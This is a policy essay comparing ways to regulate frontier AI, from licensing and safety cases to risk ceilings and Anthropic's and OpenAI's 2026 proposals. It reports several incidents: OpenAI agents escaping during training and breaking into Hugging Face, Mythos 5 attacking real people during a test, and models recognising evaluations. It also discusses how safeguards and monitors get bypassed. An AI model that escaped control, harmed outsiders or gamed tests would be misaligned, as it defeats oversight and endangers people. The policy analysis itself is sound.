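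A rule requiring approval before release would not have prevented any of this. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) had never meant to release, so the company would have had no reason to apply. A regulator that did examine the model might also have seen a safer system than the one that escaped, because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

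Approval between training and testing would also have come too late, because the agents first reached the internet during training. Salvador's training authorisation would have come early enough, if the model was large enough to need one. The board probably wouldn't have spotted the weakness in advance, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. Inspectors visiting during training, with the power to stop the run, might have taken the warning signs in May more seriously. But *Certified Safe* introduces incident reporting only after deployment, so the design might not have obliged OpenAI to tell the agency about the notes. A duty to report from the first day of training would close that gap.

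Certification could even create more occasions for such accidents, because the agency would want tests that reveal the most a model can do, like the one OpenAI was running. Salvador wants dangerous tests done in a protected environment, just as aircraft prototypes fly without passengers, but OpenAI believed it had such an environment. Salvador does propose certifying data centres, mainly to prevent theft, but the July incident suggests that inspectors should check just as carefully that models cannot get out.

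Salvador also accepts that a first version of the scheme might cover only the release of models and add approval of training later, when theft becomes a greater concern. That order is hard to defend after July 2026.

### Certification and continuous oversight

A certificate records what a regulator believed about a model when issuing it. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that regulators cannot foresee every task or setting in which a model will be used, or test it with tools that do not exist yet. Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-founded the software company Databricks, proposes an "AI Safety Management System" based on continuous, independent assessment of how AI behaves in real use. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed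 incidents and fixed them quickly would receive some legal protection. Stoica would keep pre-release testing, but only as a baseline.

Much of this is compatible with Salvador's design, which calls for regular retesting with the latest methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The design is weaker on updates, because certificates do not need regular renewal and a developer that fine-tunes a released model to fix a safety problem can generally keep it in service while repeating only some of the tests. If a model changes often, the agency could soon be relying on evidence about a version that nobody uses. Having certificates expire after a fixed period would address part of Stoica's criticism.

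The sharper disagreement is about what the government may do before anyone has been hurt. Stoica would forbid AI to do anything that is illegal for a human, and would not let regulation go further. This makes sense for harms that a court can remedy afterwards. Salvador doubts that the threat of lawsuits would be enough for the largest harms, because victims would struggle to prove negligence in a system that nobody fully understands, and the damages could exceed the company's assets. Stoica's comparison with people also has limits, because governments require doctors and drivers to qualify before they start, as Stoica acknowledges, and a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

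Stoica's system would also have done little about the Hugging Face break-in. Breaking into another company's servers was already illegal, and an assessor watching only released products would have missed the prototype. Continuous oversight would have to cover models still inside the laboratory, which would make it much like Salvador's supervised training.

### Lessons from reactors and drugs

Approval takes time, and critics say the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stifled nuclear power. Salvador accepts that licensing slowed the industry, but notes that how much is unclear because electricity generation as a whole also stagnated. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that nuclear licensing has two stages, a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. Salvador's design has a similar structure and financial risk. A developer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars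 on an authorised training run and then fail to get permission to use the result. Agreeing on the requirements during training reduces that risk but cannot remove it.

Drug regulation is a more encouraging example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 32.5 months to review a new drug in 1980 and 11 months in 2022, even though it was approving many more. Salvador expects an AI agency to speed up similarly as it accumulates standard tests and published guidance. It would also start with few applications, and could check evidence as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. But the FDA's improvement took 42 years, and its review times exclude clinical trials, which can last a decade. AI developers release a new generation of models every year or two, and Salvador thinks no company's lead lasts longer than a year. Even an 11-month review would take up most of that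 lead. Salvador therefore counts delay among the problems that could defeat the scheme, especially if it let foreign rivals overtake American companies.

The FDA's history also shows why legislators accept such delays. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and required proof that drugs worked. Any law on AI would need to settle what happens when the regulator runs out of time. If the developer may then go ahead, an understaffed agency will approve models by default. Staffing could well be a problem, since only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work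 for the government, according to figures Salvador cites.

An AI regulator would probably face more pressure than the FAA does. Aircraft makers can pass on the cost of a safety rule to airlines and passengers, and the public rarely complains that flying is too safe. An agency that rejects a drug imposes the whole loss on one company and may deprive patients of a treatment. Rejecting a frontier model would be more like rejecting a drug, because a wealthy applicant and millions of potential users would have reason to object.

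### Free speech and the power to license

In the United States, a licensing law would also have to survive court challenges under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that prevent speech instead of punishing it afterwards. Whether an AI model counts as speech is unsettled.

The closest precedent that Mark and Scher discuss concerns an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author, Bernstein, challenged a rule that required a government licence to export such software, arguing that it prevented him from teaching and publishing his work. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that software could be speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. From this and later cases, Mark and Scher conclude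 that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model and what people write with the model's help, but not the model's weights. The model has no speech rights of its own.

They therefore expect model approval to survive even if a court decides that it affects speech. Courts can accept a licensing system that gives applicants enough procedural protection, and an approval process can include such protection. The details of the certification basis would still matter. A limit on biased answers concerns what a model may say, so it would probably be easier to challenge than a requirement that the model cannot break out of its test environment.

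Mark and Scher see administrative law as a greater obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance, so a president could not create Salvador's agency by order alone. Even with a new law, the agency would have to follow rule-making procedures that may be too slow for AI, which is a problem for a scheme whose threshold and tests need frequent revision.

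Restricting research would be much harder to defend. The government classifies some nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act, and Mark and Scher consider a similar system for AI. They expect courts to presume such a system unconstitutional unless the government can show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Published research can reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model to below the certification threshold. Congress could not easily close this gap, because the research has stronger constitutional protection than the model.

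## Safety cases: showing that a model is safe enough

The weakest part of Salvador's design was its list of requirements. A safety case leaves most of that list to the developer. The regulator sets the required result, for example that a model will not help anyone kill large numbers of people, and the developer has to argue from evidence that its model achieves it. The developer can choose its own tests, but the regulator can reject the case if any necessary step in the argument fails.

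### From British reactors to AI

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI researchers use them. The offshore oil industry followed in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and the method has since spread to military aircraft, healthcare and high-rise buildings. It suits industries where the operator knows the system better than the regulator, and where two sites can be safe for different reasons.

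A safety case has five parts. The *top claim* is that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The *sub-claims* are narrower statements that would together make the top claim true, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects them. Each sub-claim eventually rests on *evidence*, such as test results or inspection records. The *assumptions* are the conditions under which the case holds. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, so that a reviewer can follow any branch down to the evidence.

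British regulators require an operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" rather than zero. This means reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. A designated person then takes responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

Safety cases usually go wrong when people write them to justify a decision they have already made. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe.

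### A small case about biological weapons

Suppose a company wants to show that its model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. It first has to specify which novices, what kind of access and what period the claim covers. A usable top claim might be that offering the model through the company's own servers for the next year will not noticeably raise the chance that someone without laboratory training makes such a weapon. The company could argue that such a person can get the model's help only by using the service or stealing the model, and then defend four sub-claims.

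| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests | Specialists spend weeks trying to get past them | Real attackers are no more skilled or patient |
| The help that still gets through is too little for a novice | Novices with and without the model attempt harmless laboratory tasks | Those tasks need the same skills as the dangerous ones |
| Everyone who uses the model goes through the safeguards | An audit of every way to reach the model | The company knows every way to reach it |
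| Nobody steals the model | Simulated break-ins | Real thieves are no better than the simulated ones |

All four have to be true. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the whole case would have only about an 81% chance of holding.

The third sub-claim is probably the weakest, because an audit of access routes covers only the routes that somebody thought of. The company has a fair chance of finding out if either of the first two is false, since testers may break through the safeguards, or novices may do much better with the model than without it.

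Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so the usual records would not have shown a problem. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, and it thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But its February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms, and the company now thinks it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

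A sound safety case about novices would also not cover other users. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Trained scientists need less help than novices, so the company would need a separate case for them.

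### Inability, safeguards and dispositions

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to do the harm in question. This argument needs no assumptions about the model's motives or the strength of its filters, but it is becoming unusable as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models matched or surpassed human experts in a growing number of fields, and Anthropic now accepts that its models may give significant help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons.

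When a model is close to a risk threshold, the safety case depends on exactly where that threshold is. Anthropic had biology experts attempt demanding tasks with Mythos 5.2, its most capable model as of November 2026. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but they gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model was still below its next threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but asks what result would have crossed it. The threshold has also changed. The Next Web reports that it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" with novel weapons and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by agreeing on the pass mark before the test.

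If a model is capable of the harm, its developer can argue that safeguards would prevent it, such as filters, identity checks, limits on what the model can access and monitors that watch its actions. For loss of control, the developer can assume that the model is trying to misbehave and argue that the company would catch it. Safeguards against misuse have become harder to bypass. AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. A safety case that relies on such safeguards therefore has to show how much effort a bypass takes and why the people who might misuse the model would not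 make that effort.

The third argument, about dispositions, is that the model would not try to do the harm, even though it could and might get away with it. This is the hardest argument to support, because the evidence comes mainly from how the model behaves in tests, what it writes about itself and what researchers can read of its internal activity. An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how badly a model's own statements can mislead. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who were not involved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it had said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models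 from other companies gave similar results.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance and law at the University of York, object mainly that AI safety cases start too late. Most rely on tests of a finished model to establish whether it is safe to release. Designers make an aircraft engine safe through years of decisions before the first test, and the tests are only part of the safety case. Feakins and colleagues recommend starting an AI safety case before training and continuing it until the developer retires the model. Their worked example covers biological weapons and deceptive models, and divides the controls between development, release and the period afterwards.

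The July 2026 escape at OpenAI happened before any release, which supports beginning the safety case earlier. The engine comparison is less convincing. An engine maker can explain why a blade of a certain thickness will survive hitting a bird, but nobody can yet explain in the same way why a given choice of training data makes a model safe. A case that begins earlier will therefore contain more evidence about the developer's care than about the model.

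They also find gaps in the reasoning of published examples. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument that the tests would have revealed the risk. Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. That precedent deserves some weight, but a regulator reviewing a case by a company with billions of dollars at stake would probably still want someone whose job is to challenge it.

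The critique also responds to the AI researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases encourages bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. It argues that a proper safety case is largely a way of collecting evidence throughout development, so Greenblatt's worry applies mainly to cases written at the end of development.

### How many tests a risk limit requires

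A regulator could ask for more than a persuasive argument and set a numerical limit. To see what that would take, suppose that a model fails in some dangerous way with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$ needs enough trials that a model failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through all of them:

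$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. One failure in the sample raises the required number of trials to about $4.7/p$.

To show that a chatbot meets a limit of $10^{-4}$ failures per conversation, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which are easy to run. But at that rate, a billion conversations would produce 100,000 failures, so a popular product needs a far stricter limit per conversation.

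The tester needs 3 billion trials without a failure to support a limit of $10^{-9}$, which is aviation's limit per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition. At one trial a second, that would take 95 years, but a developer can run 10,000 copies of a model at once and finish in three and a half days. No aircraft maker can do this with prototypes. However, if each trial is a full day of work by an AI agent, even 10,000 copies would need about 820 years.

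The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Ten thousand slightly different versions of one question are closer to one trial than to 10,000, because a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest. People who want to misuse a model search for the rare wording that works and share it, so a failure rate of one in a million on ordinary questions reveals little about how often they will succeed.

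### Models that recognise tests

Tests are also unrepresentative if the model recognises them and behaves differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports one pre-release test of Mythos 5.2 in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases.

An extreme example shows what this could do to the arithmetic. Imagine a model that fails with probability $p$ in real use but never fails in a test it recognises. If it recognises 96% of tests, only 4% of the trials reveal anything, and the tester needs

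$$\frac{3}{0.04\,p} = \frac{75}{p}$$

clean trials, or 750,000 for a limit of $10^{-4}$. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough.

AISI's figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 is such a model, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and can behave the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines some evidence Anthropic has published on how often the suspicion matters. Anthropic's audit, which used tools that read the model's internal activity, connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. However, cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed or by how much. A safety case would need that estimate to determine how far to correct the test results.

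Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it believed the situation was a simulation, because Mythos 5 believed this about real people too. Good behaviour is more convincing in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, but most of that evidence is available only after the model is in service.

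### A statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a scheme intended to set numerical limits for AI without requiring billions of trials. Levy and Perl object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require acceptable risk but never give a number for it. Under their scheme, the regulator first sets a maximum failure rate, $\delta$, and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer must then show that the system's failure rate stays below $\delta$ in those conditions.

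To test a system that recognises pedestrians, the tester takes a picture that the network classifies correctly and applies thousands of small random disturbances, such as glare or noise. Each time, the tester records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these values follow a bell curve, the tester can use the tail of the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so during the test. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than $\delta$.

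The method gave answers within 1% of the exact ones for small collision-avoidance networks, in under 16 minutes instead of hours. But Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic braking system that must fail less than once in a billion hours, and at that level it looks impractical. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which for a margin of $t$ at 99% confidence requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}$$

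pictures. With $t = 10^{-9}$, that is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$. Simply looking for failures would take 4.6 billion clean trials at the same confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, and they present the braking system as a proof of concept, without a measured failure rate.

Language models pose a further problem because the bell-curve assumption often fails when testers vary the text, for example by introducing typing errors. The estimates can still be close, and in one check they were off by at most 0.17 percentage points, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than $10^{-9}$. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar situations, which are among the main worries about frontier models.

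The scheme's first step could be useful without the second, because it would fix the pass mark before testing begins.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which runs to 186 pages, may be the closest that frontier AI has come to a full safety case. Anthropic publishes these reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, though lawmakers have begun to require similar disclosures. One part of the report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through that part's argument claim by claim.

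Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, hiding code for a later model to use, and copying itself to outside computers. The company then considers three kinds of misalignment separately: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does. For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors: roughly, how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do, and how likely Anthropic is to fail to contain it.

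Anthropic rates these factors in words rather than numbers. It rates known misalignment high for likelihood, since it has seen examples, but low for harm and for failure to contain that harm. It rates pervasive unknown misalignment very unlikely, but considers itself only "somewhat likely" to contain the harm if it occurred. A regulator could check the logic but could not multiply these ratings together and compare the result with a risk limit.

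Much of the argument depends on the first claim, that models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without Anthropic noticing. Several later claims are based on the reasoning that Anthropic would have noticed a certain problem and has not, so the problem probably does not exist. This reasoning is sound only if the first claim is true. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models are better at hiding than it believes, and AISI reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

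Anthropic's overall risk ratings have risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic rated the risk for Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and in August 2026 it raised the rating to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also corrected its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from very low to low because of the missing filters. Both changes came after an accident revealed something that the company's previous safety case had not anticipated.

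Outsiders have only partly checked the reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic also had one of its own models review the draft with access to internal messages and code. The model's review found the misalignment section largely faithful but one passage more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of an especially informative incident. A regulator would need the same access to internal messages and code for reviewers who do not depend on Anthropic.

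### Ceilings on the risk of losing control

Some researchers want a numerical limit on the probability of the worst outcomes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued in talks and interviews that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be limited to something on the order of one in 100 million per year. In 2025 Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT proposed that developers calculate the probability of losing control of advanced AI. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the odds that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere.

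With about 8 billion people alive, a $10^{-8}$ chance of extinction per year equates to an average of 80 deaths a year. Each person's risk would be a hundredth of the one in a million that Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards as broadly acceptable, so by that standard the ceiling is strict but not absurd. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but as Feakins and colleagues point out, if the severity of extinction is infinite, no model can pass however small the probability. A ceiling on probability alone avoids this difficulty because a model can, at least in principle, meet it.

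Direct testing could not show that a developer had met a limit of $10^{-8}$ per year, because the $3/p$ rule would require 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe. The developer would have to calculate the risk from smaller steps, as aircraft engineers do. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to attempt an escape, a monitor to miss it, staff to fail to contain it and the escaped model to be capable of enormous harm. If the chance of an attempt in a given year is one in 100, and each later step has a one in 100 chance given the steps before it, the total risk is $10^{-8}$ per year. Showing that the probability of a single step is below one in 100 takes only about 300 trials in which that step does not occur.

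A single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, just as a power failure can disable two flight computers that share a supply. A model that recognises tests and conceals its plans could defeat the monitor, mislead the staff and spoil the trials meant to measure each step. If such a model had a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the true risk would be at least 10,000 times the ceiling, however good the separate results looked.

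A regulator could still use a ceiling to refuse permission when a developer's own estimate exceeds it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. His estimate covers more than loss of control and is not an annual figure, but no plausible conversion brings it near one in 100 million. The regulator could also use the ceiling to decide which protections each capability requires, and then enforce those protections. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends something similar for companies, because capabilities are much easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe.

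If the law instead required developers to prove that their risk was below the ceiling, nobody could currently get a licence for a model capable of escaping control. The limit would work as a ban until the science improved, which some of its supporters would want. Either way, the law would have to specify what happens when an estimate exceeds the ceiling, because the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying even when the agency's own estimate was over the limit.

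## Anthropic's 2026 proposal to test models and block unsafe ones

A risk ceiling does little unless someone can stop a company that exceeds it. In June 2026, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked the American government to take that power over Anthropic and its competitors. Anthropic released a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, with the essay. Axios reported that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

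### Amodei's argument

Amodei explained why Anthropic had previously asked for less regulation. In 2023 and 2024 the company already thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might act against its own developers. But nobody knew what form these dangers would take or how to test for them, so an early law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting the resulting evidence to help legislators write better rules later. Amodei thinks the hacking ability of Mythos Preview means that waiting is no longer justified. He expects biological risks to follow, and perhaps serious misbehaviour by autonomous systems soon after.

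He now compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He says an agency like the FAA should require technical tests of frontier models and block or reverse the release of any that fail. The agency could run the tests itself, or authorise and inspect private organisations that run them.

One of Amodei's own observations fits poorly with the comparison to aircraft certification. He writes that when Anthropic gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Aircraft certification depends on such a list, which regulators have corrected over decades of accidents. Anthropic's Framework mostly avoids one, and its test is whether a developer's models, with their safeguards,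 pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In that respect it is closer to a safety case than to the FAA's rulebook.

Amodei also doubts that the aircraft comparison will hold for long. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material that could go into a weapon, and would then threaten humanity as a whole. Governments might then need harsher measures, particularly against biological weapons, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He does not want to write those rules yet, for much the same reason that he did not want an FAA for AI in 2024. But the essay gives no test for when they are needed. Amodei also complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely, so by his own reasoning a legislature that waited for clear signs of the nuclear stage would act late.

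### Which developers and which risks

Anthropic (2026) would apply the rules to a developer that trains models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The money thresholds largely determine who is covered. Heim and Koessler estimate that a model trained with ten times the threshold compute cost about $70 million in chip time, so a company could train one, and even release it with open weights, yet stay below both money thresholds and have no duties. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train and suggests adding a threshold based on capability later. The agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

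The duties concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. A covered developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses these risks and decides what to release. It would name the officer responsible and certify each year that it had followed the framework. It would also have to protect its models from theft by outsiders and employees, and test those defences regularly.

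The developer would publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities, behaviour and test results, when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of the four areas or had materially weaker safeguards. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk report covering all its public models and any substantially riskier ones it used internally. An outsider reading the report should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone who knew everything the company knew. Anthropic might have trouble meeting that standard, since the AI model that reviewed a draft of its August 2026 report objected to the removal of an especially informative incident.

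### Outside evaluators

Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, test the most capable models and question the company. It would then state in a published review whether the report was rigorous, whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate. The developer could generally restrict the publication only of confidential information. This would improve on METR's review of Anthropic's own risk report, because Anthropic had the right to veto that review.

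Anthropic recognises that companies may seek out the least demanding evaluator, which it calls "evaluator shopping". Suppose that each of five evaluators has an 80% chance of spotting a serious danger in a model, independently of the others. A developer assigned one at random would get an unfavourable review 80% of the time. If it could try all five and publish only the most favourable review, the danger would be revealed only when all five spotted it, which happens $0.8^5$ or about 33% of the time. These figures are invented, and shopping would help developers less in practice because real evaluators would tend to miss the same things. But evaluators who wanted business would also have a reason to become more lenient over time.

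As a remedy, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators, partly on how well they explain their reasoning in public, and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund. Random assignment would probably help more than any rule about conflicts of interest, because an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing a particular client. But it requires a pool of good evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that the field is still immature.

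### Reporting incidents

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or of learning facts that would make a reasonable person believe it had happened. The definition covers theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

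The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 might not have qualified as an incident. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI could have argued that agents leaving each other notes were not deceiving the company. If OpenAI had dated the incident from its security alert on July 19, it would have had until August 3 to report it, more than two weeks after Hugging Face told the public. But the reasonable-belief rule could have led to an earlier report, because a team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity in late May. A report due 15 days later would have reached the government in mid-June, before the break-in.

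### When the agency could act

Anthropic is firm about penalties for lying, for skipping required evaluations and for failing to report incidents. It is much less definite about blocking models, and offers legislators a set of options. In the main one, an agency would review the published documents and could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or evaluations.
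- The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use.

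Legislators could limit these powers by requiring the agency to sue, with fast or provisional orders when a catastrophe is imminent. They could forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, so that only the four violations would be grounds for action. They could also require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a quick appeal. Anthropic had reason to worry about arbitrary treatment. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. On June 12, two days after the essay appeared, the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

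### How far the aviation comparison holds

Under Anthropic's Framework, a developer could release a model without prior approval, and the agency would need a reason to intervene. An airliner, by contrast, may not carry passengers until the FAA approves it. Amodei's essay calls for blocking releases as well as reversing them, but the Framework does not make developers wait for the evaluator. The system card is due when the model comes out, and the evaluator's published review covers the latest six-monthly report. A model released shortly after one report could therefore be in use for months before the evaluator published anything about it.

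The agency would differ most from the FAA in being barred from acting on its own assessment. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA could have grounded the aircraft based on its own analysis, although it chose not to. The AI agency could not block a model as unsafe unless the developer or its evaluator had reached the same conclusion. It would have some indirect leverage, since it could find that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. Anthropic would also like the government eventually to be able to do the evaluator's work itself, and a government evaluator's finding might then be enough.

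The Framework also sets no pass mark, because it leaves "significant risk" undefined, whereas aviation regulators put a number on "extremely improbable". In its August report, Anthropic called the risk from misaligned models "low", and an agency could not tell from the Framework whether a low risk is significant. None of the listed remedies would stop a training run, so the agency would have less power early in a model's development than Salvador's certification board.

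Anthropic's scheme is stricter than aviation practice about evaluators' independence. Boeing pays the employees who certify its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, while evaluators under the scheme could not have a financial interest in the developer and would publish their disagreements.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Amodei's essay, would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would conduct the evaluations once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer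 could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, argues that "mandatory" here is close to "advisory". A developer that ignored a warning would still face bad publicity and possible lawsuits. Khan thinks this could work for most risks but not for the worst, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. The deadline rule, which resembles the 60-day limit in the American drug law of 1938, would also weaken the system most when CAISI was busiest. Khan would instead give CAISI a limited extension or enough money to keep up. A House draft from the same month implied funding of about $100 million a year.

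OpenAI's proposal would have the government examine a model before release but not let it block the model. Anthropic's would let the government block a model, but probably not until after release, and perhaps only on the basis of someone else's finding. A law that let the government examine a model and block it before release would be much closer to how the FAA regulates than either proposal.

OpenAI's plan for incidents is narrower than Anthropic's because it would require reports only about deployed models, which would probably have excluded the July escape. But it would have outside assessors regularly examine powerful models in internal use and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Khan objects that nobody has agreed how to measure this. Khan also worries that Congress could override state laws at once, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests, so neither set of rules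 would be working in the meantime.

### The draft bill of October 2026

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals" of the Advanced AI Framework, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). However, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) suggest large differences between the draft and the framework.

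| | Framework, June | Draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that justifies blocking a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | The agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Qualifications of evaluators | Published standards and possibly licences | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
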